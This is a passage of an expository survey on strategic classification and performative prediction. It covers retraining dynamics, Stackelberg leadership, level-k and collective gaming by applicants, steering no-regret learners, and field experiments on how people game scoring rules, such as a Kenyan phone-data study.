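When a bank refits often, it catches applicants partway through their response, so each correction is smaller. When it waits four months or more between refits, the slope never settles. In simulations by Conger and colleagues, the population likewise swung most when the classifier was slow. But frequent refitting doesn't help when the data move in the same direction as the rule and by a larger amount, as in the example where each forecast θ produces an outcome of 1 + 2θ.

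A bank looking for the leader's optimum has to wait longer before judging a new rule. When the savings bank with v = 1 moves from the stable slope to that optimum, its loss rises at first, so it would reject the new rule if it judged it on the first day. If applicants adjust at the same gradual pace, the loss takes a month to fall below its old level.

How long the learner must wait for agents to adapt varies greatly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, suggests traffic may settle within hours of new route recommendations, while loan applicants may need years to learn how a model works. The lender may also have to wait years to see who defaults, which makes monthly refitting on true outcomes unrealistic. If a method needs real data and agents adapt too slowly for it to finish in a practical time, the survey identifies "no solution to this problem".

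A learner may also need to limit how often it releases a new rule. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, observe that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method uses the data from each release to narrow the range of rules still worth considering. It ends with a set of rules from which the learner picks at random. This mixture is stable, meaning that no single rule would have done better on the resulting data.

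For rules with d parameters, the method needs roughly d log(1/δ) releases, where δ is the most that another rule could improve on the mixture. Halving δ therefore adds a roughly fixed number of releases, whereas with earlier methods for this general problem it multiplied the number needed. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better when δ is small. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the rules in the mixture gives a single stable rule. Near that limit, ordinary retraining can take hundreds of rounds.

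Even with fewer releases, the learner must wait just as long after each one, because the method assumes that the data already reflect the agents' response to the new rule. If a lender's applicants took a year to adapt, the method could still take decades.

### When both sides can choose their speed

Zrnic and colleagues let only the learner choose its speed, reasoning that large platforms can detect how fast their data are shifting. They acknowledge that agents may choose theirs too. If both sides want to lead, both have a reason to slow down, perhaps so much that they stop interacting. Cournot's spring owners would face a similar problem if both produced the leader's output of 60, because the price would be zero and neither would earn anything.

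This objection is weaker when both sides prefer the same order, as in the linear example, or when the agents are a large, unorganised population. Separate loan applicants can't agree to adapt slowly, and each gains by adapting to the current rule promptly. But a large spam operation can choose its pace. If it starts rewriting its emails every hour, a filter that retrains every few hours is no longer the faster side.

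A learner that tries to lead by being slow also has to avoid updating early, since a refit lowers its loss until the agents react. If a bank's applicants expect an early refit, they have less reason to adapt to the announced rule. A slow approval process that the bank can't skip would make its schedule easier to believe.

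## What happens when agents look beyond the current rule?

A player who best-responds to the last move is easy to steer, because an opponent who knows this can choose a move for the response it will bring in the next round. For example, a spring owner who keeps producing 60 leads a Cournot rival to cut production to 30. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tested whether people would discover this for themselves.

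More than 600 people played a Cournot duopoly against a computer for 40 rounds. The price was 109 minus total output, but never below zero, and each unit cost 1 to produce. In the Nash equilibrium, both firms produce 36 and earn 1,296 per round. If a leader commits to 54, the follower's best response is 27, and the leader earns 1,458.

The computer used one of five rules: best response, fictitious play, imitation of whichever firm had just earned more, reinforcement learning (which favours outputs that have earned high profits), or trial and error (which keeps moving output in the same direction while profits rise). Players knew that a fixed algorithm chose the computer's output, but not which one. Fifty people played in a laboratory for money, and the rest played online for a place on a public high-score table.

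| Computer's rule | People's average output online | Computer's average output |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 52 | 28 |
| Trial and error | 49 | 32 |
| Fictitious play | 46 | 32 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47 | 36 |
| Imitation | 46 | 48 |

People pulled ahead of the computer almost at once when it played best response, but took longer when it used fictitious play, which responds to the slowly changing average of past outputs.

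High output alone doesn't prove foresight, and first-time players earned slightly less than the Nash profit against a computer that played best responses. But people who played again earned more than the Nash profit. They also earned more than a simulated player that knew the computer's next output exactly but ignored its own influence on later outputs. They could do this only by influencing those later outputs. However, online players chose whether to play again, so the repeaters may have been unusually keen or able.

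One player found something better than leading, a cycle of four outputs that the player repeated with slight variations. Without the random noise in the computer's choices, it works like this:

| Player's output | Computer's output | Player's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The player floods the market, which drives the computer out, and then profits for three rounds while the computer returns. The player averages 1,520 per round, only 2 less than the best possible cycle. The player first commented "tried to trick him" and later "tricked him".

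Schipper (2019), in *Dynamic exploitation of myopic best response*, showed that the best way to control a myopic rival in this kind of duopoly involves a cycle. The cycle depends on the price never falling below zero, which limits the cost of flooding the market to 108. If the price could go negative, flooding would cost 3,564, and no plan would beat producing 54 every round in the long run.

Only imitation resisted this kind of exploitation. Both firms sell at the same price, so the firm that produces more earns more whenever the price is above cost, and the imitator copies its output. So when a player raises output, the imitator does too. People earned less than half as much against imitation as against best response, but the computer also did poorly.

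People were less aggressive towards each other than towards the computers. In an earlier, similar experiment with human opponents, participants produced about 9% less than the Nash output, compared with 33% more against the computers (17% more in the laboratory). Of the five rules, best response and fictitious play described behavior between people best and behavior towards computers worst. Models with myopic agents may therefore fit people least well when people think they can steer the algorithm they face.

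A bank that retrains on its latest data resembles the best-response program. But the program reacted to one person's output, while a bank reacts to thousands of applications, so a loan applicant has less influence over the bank than a player had over the program.

### Agents who come back

Foresight is most useful to an agent who deals with the same learner repeatedly and supplies much of its data. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tutoring school that prepares students for an exam. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users of a recommendation system as leaders who consider how their response to each item will affect future recommendations.

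An agent that looks beyond the current rule may accept a loss now to mislead the learner. Suppose the learner is a seller who offers a product at 50, and who will raise the price if the buyer accepts and lower it if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the product at 80 gains 30 by accepting. But if the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that the buyer values it at less than 50 and charges less from then on.

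Haghtalab and colleagues weaken this incentive by making the learner slow to react. They assume that a payoff t rounds away is worth γᵗ as much to the agent as one today, where γ is below 1. This may be because the agent is impatient or might leave. If the agent can gain at most 1 per round and the learner ignores each response for D rounds, the most that misleading it can gain is

γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ)

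To ensure that the agent gives up less than 0.01 today, the learner has to wait 66 rounds if the agent's discount factor γ is 0.9, and 917 if it is 0.99.

When manipulation costs rise smoothly, an agent who gives up little payoff must stay close to the best response. In the savings example, borrowing δ more or less than the best amount lowers an applicant's payoff by δ²/2k. If k = 1 and the applicant will give up at most 0.01, the amount borrowed can be off by at most 0.14. The learner then needs a method that tolerates small errors in its data. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the method Dong and colleagues used for myopic agents, which improves a rule through small experiments, tolerates such errors.

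To create the delay, they run D copies of that method in rotation. With a delay of 66 rounds, the first copy sets the rule in rounds 1, 67, 133 and so on, and learns only from those rounds. For d features and T rounds, Stackelberg regret against myopic agents grows at most in proportion to √d T^(3/4). Each copy plays T/D rounds, so the total for all D copies is proportional to

D × √d (T/D)^(3/4) = D^(1/4) √d T^(3/4)

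The delay is roughly proportional to the agent's horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ). Apart from logarithmic factors, the full bound is therefore H^(1/4) √d T^(3/4) + d². Over a long game, the bound on average regret per round is about √d (H/T)^(1/4), which for a given d depends on the game's length relative to the agent's horizon. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the learner needs about ten times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

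Slow updating can also make the learner a leader by giving agents time to respond, but the delay here is meant to remove their reason to respond falsely. The learner must know γ to set the delay, and the agent must know that the learner will keep to it. The model also assumes that only agents with a negative label manipulate their features.

The main weakness of this approach is that it requires agents to be less patient than the learner. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a "No Learning Theorem" for pricing, which states that a seller facing a patient, strategic buyer with a fixed valuation can't do better than charge the best single-round price forever.

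Suppose a buyer values a product at either 100 or 40, with equal probability. A fixed price of 100 earns the seller 50 per round on average. To earn more, the seller might start at 100 and drop to 40 for anyone who refuses. A buyer who values the product at 100 gains nothing by accepting the first offer, but gains 60 in every later round by refusing it. Both kinds of buyer therefore refuse, and the seller then earns only 40 per round.

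Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is an unusual case. They prove that in randomly generated games between a leader and an equally patient follower, the chance that the leader can gain by learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows. This result is encouraging, but lending and admissions aren't random games, and an applicant who wants a lenient rule may have much the same incentives as the buyer in the pricing case.

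The leader also has to commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. Without that commitment, agents may hide what they can do, as in the "ratchet effect", where a firm produces less so that its regulator won't set a tougher target.

### Outguessing the other applicants

A single applicant who can't influence the bank may still predict what it will do. Similarly, in hiring, if everyone fills their résumé with the same keywords, those words will soon stop raising the model's scores, so an applicant who expects this may choose different ones.

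Zhu and colleagues model this with level-k reasoning, an idea from behavioral economics. A level-0 agent leaves its data unchanged, and a level-1 agent best-responds to the current rule, as in the basic model. An agent at level k ≥ 2 best-responds to the rule the learner would fit if everyone else were at level k − 1.

Let G(θ) be the rule that the learner fits after level-1 agents have responded to rule θ. Level-2 agents respond to G(θ), and level-3 agents to G(G(θ)). If all agents are at level 2, one refit has the same effect as two refits with level-1 agents, because level-2 agents already anticipate the first. The table shows this for the savings bank with v = 1.

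| Refit | Slope, all level 1 | Slope, all level 2 | Slope, all level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.610 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.729 | 0.701 |
| 3 | 0.610 | 0.701 | 0.678 |
| Stable slope | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.682 |

Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds generally under the usual condition for convergence, that c = εβ/γ is below 1. If a share αₖ of agents reason at level k, each refit multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most

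α₁c + α₂c² + α₃c³ + …

With c = 0.8, the factor is 0.8 if all agents are at level 1, 0.72 if half are at level 2, and 0.64 if all are at level 2. Cutting the distance to a thousandth of its starting value then takes at most 31, 22 and 16 refits. In a credit simulation with agents at levels 1 and 2, retraining also settled faster when more agents were at level 2.

The extra reasoning doesn't help agents in the long run. Refitting doesn't change the stable rule, so agents at every level expect it to stay the same and respond the same way. The mix of levels therefore affects neither the stable rule nor the agents' payoffs under it. An agent can gain by outguessing the others only while the rule is still changing.

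The savings bank example shows why the condition on c matters. With v = 8, retraining against level-1 applicants ends in a cycle between slopes of 0.854 and 0.146. If all applicants are at level 2, the slope settles at 0.854. These applicants expect everyone else to borrow heavily and the bank to cut the slope to 0.146, so they borrow very little. The bank then has no reason to change the slope, so their prediction is wrong every time. The bank's avoidable loss is 0.146, far below the 0.582 at the usual stable slope.

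### Acting together

Level-k agents can predict the learner's next rule but can't change it, because each agent contributes too small a share of the learner's data. Agents who coordinate can change it, so they can act as leaders, with the learner as follower. Zhu and colleagues define the best collective strategy as the one with the highest average payoff after the learner has refitted to the resulting data.

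Suppose a delivery app predicts trip times from the times drivers report. Trips take 30 minutes, but the drivers want the app to predict 40 to give them more time for each delivery. A single driver who reports 40 minutes barely affects the prediction, but if all the drivers do it, the app predicts 40. Zhu and colleagues use a similar example, in which agents can change their labels but not their features, to show that the gain from coordination can be arbitrarily large.

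If v = 1 and the average k is 2, the savings bank's applicants would gain 0.47 each on average by agreeing not to borrow. But the slope would then rise from 0.682 to 1, which hurts people with little savings. Applicants with k = 3 would be worse off if their savings were more than 0.73 standard deviations below average. These applicants would have a reason to reject the agreement, and every applicant would be tempted to break it.

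To find out when coordination is worthwhile, Zhu and colleagues compare the agents' average payoffs under the collective strategy and at the selfish equilibrium. They call the difference B, the benefit of coordination, and prove that

B ≤ Φ²/2ρ, where Φ = aᵀH⁻¹g

Here, a measures how the agents' average payoff would change if the rule moved away from the stable one. The vector g is the gradient of the learner's loss at the stable rule on the collective's data, and H is the curvature of that loss on the selfish data. The product −H⁻¹g is roughly how far the collective's data would move the rule, so Φ is roughly the agents' gain from that movement, up to sign. The number ρ measures how quickly the gains level off as agents shift from the selfish strategy to the collective one.

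The collective gains most when it can easily push the rule in a direction it cares about. A flat loss helps because small changes in the data then move the rule a long way. The proof assumes that the data are the same whether all agents adopt a strategy halfway between two others or half adopt one and half adopt the other.

In an example that meets this assumption, the learner estimates the centre of data that lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the middle of the triangle. Agents want the estimate to be close to two of the corners and to their own data point. If they spread evenly over all three corners, the estimate is in the middle and no agent gains by moving alone. If they all leave the third corner and split evenly between the other two, each gains 0.75, compared with the bound of 1.

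The bound is zero when the agents' payoff is a fixed multiple of the learner's loss. A small step away from the stable rule barely changes the learner's loss on the current data, so it barely changes the agents' payoff, and they gain nothing by steering. If the multiple is positive, the agents gain in proportion to what the learner loses, and they lose as much by steering as they gain. If it is negative, both sides want the same thing, and the agents already achieve it by acting selfishly. The bound is also zero if the agents don't care which rule the learner uses.

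A larger collective isn't always better off. In a credit simulation where the learner and the collective had directly opposed aims, members did best when the collective was tiny, because the learner hardly reacted to them. In another simulation, where the collective wanted the learner to adopt a particular model, a strategy designed for 30% of the group worked best at that size and pushed the model too far when more people joined.

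Collectives can also make retraining more stable. If a share α of agents join a collective that follows a fixed strategy and the rest respond selfishly, each refit multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most (1 − α)c. With c = 0.8 and half the agents in the collective, this bound falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

### Steering a learning algorithm

Many learners use algorithms with low ordinary regret. Ordinary regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so keeping it low doesn't prevent the opponent from choosing those moves strategically. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), an opponent who steers some of these algorithms can earn more than a Stackelberg leader, and the difference grows in proportion to the length of the game.

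For example, in the two-spring game, suppose the rival best-responds to the average of the owner's past outputs, which keeps the rival's regret low in this game. The owner produces 60 for 100 rounds, which brings the rival's output down to 30, and then switches to 45, the best response to 30. Because the average still includes the old outputs, the rival's output rises only to 32.5 over the next 50 rounds. The owner earns about 1,960 per round after the switch and 1,854 per round overall, compared with 1,800 for a leader who never switches. If both stages last ten times as long, the owner's average profit per round is almost the same, so the total gain over that leader is about ten times as large.

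A bank that pools all its past applications has the same weakness. A large agent could supply honest data for years until the bank adopts a lenient rule, then exploit that rule while the old data still outweigh the new.

A learner can protect itself by meeting a stricter test, low swap regret. Swap regret measures how much the learner could have gained by switching from one action to another in every round where it used the first. The rival's swap regret is high because it could have earned more by producing 37.5, the best response to 45, in every round where it produced more than 30. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that against learners with low swap regret, an opponent can do no better than the Stackelberg strategy.

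In a zero-sum game, low ordinary regret is enough to limit what a forward-looking opponent can gain. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) describes the learner's regret as a "potentially harvestable reservoir", because an opponent's total winnings can exceed the value of the game over all rounds by at most that regret. If regret per round shrinks to zero, so does the opponent's extra gain per round.

An opponent may also be unable to compute a nearly optimal steering plan in a reasonable time, even if it knows the learner's payoffs and algorithm. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* reports this for multiplicative weights, a common algorithm that favours actions with higher past payoffs.

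An opponent who doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to experiment, and experiments are slow when the learner has a long memory. After 1,000 rounds at 60, a spring owner who wants to see how the rival responds to an average of 50 would have to produce 40 for another 1,000 rounds. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* cites a proof that finding the best commitment by experimenting can take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the learner's number of actions. The paper instead gives a method for finding a commitment that no small change would improve much. The time needed grows far more slowly with the size of the game, but exponentially with the precision required.

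### Misleading your own software

When both sides use learning algorithms, people can influence the outcome through what they tell their own software. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies a Cournot duopoly in which each owner reports a production cost to a program, and the programs then choose outputs repeatedly. In this game, the average play of any two regret-minimizing programs approaches the Nash equilibrium for the reported costs.

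If the price is 240 minus total output and each unit costs 120 to produce, their numerical example becomes the two-springs market, with the same profits as before.

| Reported costs | Outputs | True profits |
|---|---|---|
| 120 and 120 | 40 and 40 | 1,600 and 1,600 |
| 90 and 120 | 60 and 30 | 1,800 and 900 |
| 96 and 96 | 48 and 48 | 1,152 and 1,152 |

When an owner reports a cost of 90, its program produces too much for the true cost, but the rival's program responds by producing less, and the owner earns the Stackelberg leader's profit. The rival has the same incentive to understate its cost. When both do so, the reports settle at 96 each, and both owners earn less than if they had both told the truth.

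*Beyond myopic best response (in Cournot competition)* studies a cruder version in which each of many firms either maximises profit or acts as if production cost nothing. Simple adjustment processes reach an equilibrium of this game too.

Kolumbus and Nisan also give an example in which misreporting leaves both users better off than honest reports would. In two-action games similar to matching pennies, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Each user in these games can often gain by misreporting if the other reports honestly, but at equilibrium both earn exactly what they would have earned by reporting honestly.

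In the Cournot duopoly, honest reports are an equilibrium only if at least one firm would produce nothing or neither firm has production costs. Cournot's original springs, which had no production costs, are safe from this manipulation because an owner can't report a cost below zero.

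## What do experiments and field data show?

The models so far assume that agents know the rule, choose their best response to it, and respond again whenever the learner refits. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports the most direct test of these assumptions on real people, a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. The experiment tests how people respond to a fixed rule, but not what happens when the learner refits the rule to their responses.

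### Paying people to look rich

At the time of the experiment, about 27% of Kenyan adults had a "digital credit" loan, which lenders grant based on app data about how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations prevented Björkegren and colleagues from making such loans, so they built an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level, and paid participants according to the traits inferred from that data. One message offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if the app classified the participant as a high earner. Others offered rewards for using the phone like an intelligent person or like someone with advanced technical skills.

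Each payment was meant to match the participant's true characteristic, so anyone who earned more by changing their phone habits added to the learner's error. Participants who knew the rule earned $3.50 to $4 a week on average, a little less than the typical digital loan of $4.80.

### What it costs to change a habit

Before testing these rules, the researchers measured manipulation costs. Each week they offered randomly chosen participants a payment for one behavior, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The amount was also random, and sometimes a penalty. They compared participants' behavior in these weeks with the same participants' behavior when phone use didn't affect their pay.

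They estimated costs from these responses by assuming that changing a behavior by m costs cm²/2, as in the savings example. Under this assumption, someone paid b cents per action changes the behavior by b/c. The estimated c was 0.48 for making a call and 0.035 for sending a text, so one cent per action would bring about 2 extra calls or 29 extra texts a week. Receiving calls was more than twice as hard to manipulate as making them.

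Many of the individual estimates are rough. In a direct comparison, for example, one cent per text brought 24.5 more texts, with a standard error of 16.1. But together the data leave little doubt that people did more of what they were paid to do. Their responses grew roughly in proportion to the payment, as the assumed costs imply, although penalties had less effect than rewards.

Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. This is the kind of variation that spoils the savings bank's data. When the researchers left unexplained differences between people out of their model, it predicted the errors of disclosed rules no better than assuming that nobody would respond.

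### Ordinary and robust rules

The experiment then compared two ways of choosing a rule. The ordinary method, LASSO, fits a linear rule and drops weak features. It used data from weeks when nobody had a reason to change their behavior. The robust method used the estimated costs to look for the leader's optimum, the rule with the smallest error after people respond. Each rule could use at most three features. These are the payments per action for looking like a high earner.

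| Behavior | Ordinary rule (cents) | Robust rule (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Call made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls but much less on texts, which people can easily change.

Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the payment for each behavior and could use a calculator to work out their earnings. The next table gives the typical gap between what the rule paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged over all the characteristics. (It is the root mean squared error, which gives large gaps extra weight.)

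| | Ordinary rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| No reason to change behavior | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Payment offered, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Payment offered, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rules raised their error by 23%. The robust rules, when disclosed, had an error 9.3% higher than that of the ordinary rules when kept secret. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported about 8% for this second figure. The later version is listed in the American Economic Review's *Forthcoming Articles*, and that version's August 2026 online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives the same errors as the table.

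The 9.3% is the loss to a learner that switches from a secret ordinary rule to a public robust one. The public robust rules did 11% worse than secret robust rules.

Keeping the rule secret worked well in the short run. Participants who did not see the rule mostly guessed wrong, and only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behavior went in the direction the rule rewarded. With disclosure, the share rose to 75%, but most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Based on the estimated costs, disclosing the ordinary rule for income should have led people to make about 1.3 more calls a week and send 11 fewer texts. Participants made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts, but the standard errors were 12.9 and 11, so the results are consistent with both the model's predictions and no response.

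### How far to trust the 23%

The robust rules' advantage looks fairly secure when all the characteristics are taken together, but for income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily be due to chance. The researchers also favored characteristics for which the two methods produced clearly different rules, and they acknowledge that these may be unusually easy to game. A lender choosing a characteristic for other reasons would probably gain less from the robust rules.

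The harm from disclosure is less certain. Some participants had already practised changing the same behaviors, because the researchers had earlier paid them to do so. In the online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues repeat the comparison without these participants. The disclosed robust rules still had a smaller error than the disclosed ordinary ones ($4.11 against $4.68). But the ordinary rules had a larger error when secret ($5.12) than when disclosed, so disclosure no longer appears to do any harm. The figure for secret rules is much noisier in this smaller sample, which may fully explain the reversal.

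People also gamed the ordinary rules less than the model predicted. With disclosure, the error of those rules was $4.64, far below the predicted $7.78. The error of the robust rules was $4.13, close to the predicted $4.02. The model was better at predicting which rules would do badly than how badly they would do. Its predictions are good enough for avoiding the worst rules, but a learner that relied on the predicted errors would greatly overestimate the benefit of switching to the robust rules.

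A cruder method might do nearly as well as the robust rule. In a simulation based on the estimated costs, the ordinary income rule had an error of $3.88 after gaming and the robust rule $3.59. Fitting an ordinary rule without the half of the features that were easiest to manipulate gave $3.60. For predicting intelligence, however, excluding those features did slightly worse than the ordinary rule. The researchers also asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but an income rule based on them had a simulated error of $3.64.

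Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence scores, so even without gaming, rules for predicting these two characteristics did little better than paying everyone the same. Real lenders may have more predictive data, so gaming could reduce their accuracy more. They also use more complicated rules, whereas the researchers rounded payments because focus group participants had struggled with decimals.

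### Retraining on simulated people

Björkegren and colleagues studied retraining only by computer simulation, so no participant in Kenya faced a rule refitted to gamed data. In the 2020 version, they use the term "industry approach" for the usual practice, in which a company keeps its rule secret and updates it periodically.

The simulated learner predicts an outcome from three features. In unmanipulated data, the outcome is 0.2 + 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ plus a little noise, so x₁ is by far the most informative feature, but it is the easiest to change. Some people can change their features ten times as easily as others. In the 2020 version, these are the people whose x₁ is above 0.2 before manipulation, while in the later version they are a random half. The table shows the average squared error after people respond to each rule.

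| Rule | 2020 version, refitted to all past data | Later version, refitted to latest round | Later version, refitted to all past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 3,961 | 4,198 | 4,198 |
| 1st refit | 626 | 1,491 | 1,491 |
| 2nd refit | 8.4 | 4,215 | 10.1 |
| 3rd refit | 4.4 | 1,488 | 8.6 |
| 1,000th refit | 1.96 | 8,401 | 7.19 |
| Robust rule | 1.94 | 6.86 | 6.86 |

A learner that uses only the latest round never settles on a rule. The first rule gives x₁ a weight of about 3, so half the people in the later version raise x₁ by 3 and the other half by 30. Because the natural standard deviation of x₁ is only 1, these changes make it almost useless for predicting the outcome, and the refit cuts its weight to nearly zero. The rule then alternates between high and low weights on x₁, like the savings bank's slope.

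Using all past data stops the cycle, much as fictitious play did for Theocharis's firms. In the 2020 version, the error fell by more than 99% after two refits and was within 9% of the robust rule's by the 100th. According to the paper, the learner would have to announce over a thousand rules to approach equilibrium, but that many are needed only for the last small improvements. In the later version, retraining stops reducing the error when it is about 5% above the robust rule's.

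The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to show how badly standard methods can fail. Gaming raises the squared error from 0.25 to about 4,200 in the simulation, while disclosing the ordinary rules in Kenya raised it by about half. The simulation covers the retraining part of the industry approach but not the secrecy, because the simulated people know each new rule exactly and respond in full. The Kenyan participants who had to guess the rule responded very differently.

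Björkegren and colleagues ran a second simulation, which is more realistic because it uses the manipulation costs estimated in Kenya. They refitted an ordinary rule to the latest round each time. After about four rounds it did almost as well as the robust rule, but then it got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule eventually did worse than before any retraining. A lender retraining this way would do best to stop after a few refits, but it might not see the need to, since a refitted rule can look accurate on the data used to fit it.

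### Gaming outside experiments

Plenty of evidence shows that people respond to the rules used to judge them, most of it from economists studying government programs. In Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to seem poorer. In Colombia, Camacho and Conover studied a rule for deciding who was poor enough for public benefits. After local officials learned how the rule worked, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. Björkegren and colleagues cite both studies, along with research on gaming in response to public report cards for health-care providers.

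These studies show that people respond, but not that they choose the best response. To test that, a researcher would need to know how much effort or money each alternative would have taken. The person who games the rule may also not be the person being scored. In Colombia, the manipulation followed the rule's disclosure to officials, and in New York, teachers raised borderline scores on exit exams.

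Some agents plan further ahead than the basic model allows. One fraudster spent several months studying an African digital lender's decisions, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared. A myopic agent would have had no reason to experiment for months. In Chile, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found that stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish could backfire, because vendors learned how the inspections worked and became better at evading them.

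### When people misread the rule

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) told participants how a rule weighted each feature and what it would cost to change each one, so their choices could be compared with the best response. Participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias was stronger when the rule had more features or very unequal weights. Some participants also put too much effort into whichever feature started lowest.

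Suppose a college gives grades a weight of 0.8 and essays 0.2, and admits anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant has 40 for grades and 70 for essays, for a score of 46. If effort rises with the square of each change, the applicant can get in with the least effort by raising grades by 16.5 points and essays by 4.1. But if the applicant thinks the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, they believe their score is already 52. They raise grades by 9.2 and essays by 6.2, reach a true score of only 54.6, and are rejected. An applicant with the same mistaken belief who starts at 50 for both would reach 60.8, with 31% more effort than necessary.

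Ebrahimi and colleagues show that the college can benefit when applicants game its rule badly, but it can also lose if qualified applicants fall short while unqualified ones overshoot.

Such mistakes are a bigger problem for a learner that leads than for one that retrains, because only the leader has to predict people's responses.

### Asking a chatbot what to change

Applicants can now ask a language model for advice, which could bring them closer to the best response or further from it. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings: hiring, loans, law school, personal income and public assistance. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised each person on how much effort to put into each feature, without seeing the decision rule. Xie and colleagues compared this advice with the responses of theoretical agents who knew the rule and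 weighed its rewards against the effort required.

On average, the advice raised people's scores about as much as the theoretical response did, and GPT-5 raised them more in two settings. Those higher scores may just reflect more effort, since the theoretical agents stop when more effort is no longer worthwhile. They don't show that GPT-5 improved on the best response.

The advice also spread effort more evenly across features and varied more from person to person. Under a linear rule, the model's agents all make the same changes, so an intercept can cancel them. With varied advice, the data may become harder to use even if the average response matches the theory.

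These results come from simulated people who follow the advice exactly. The decision rule also stays fixed, so the study does not show how advisers would react to retraining.

### No real second round

A search found no studies that follow either real people or language models acting as the agents through several rounds of retraining and response. The laboratory duopoly had real rounds of interaction but no learner fitting a rule to data. The spam experiments used recorded mail, so the senders could not respond to the filters.

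Researchers have measured how people respond to a fixed rule. People change the behavior it rewards, some much more easily than others, and they often misjudge which changes matter most. In Kenya, a rule that accounted for gaming did better than one that did not. The evidence that repeated retraining can cycle, settle after a few refits or need a thousand to settle comes from mathematics and simulated agents, even where the manipulation costs come from real people.
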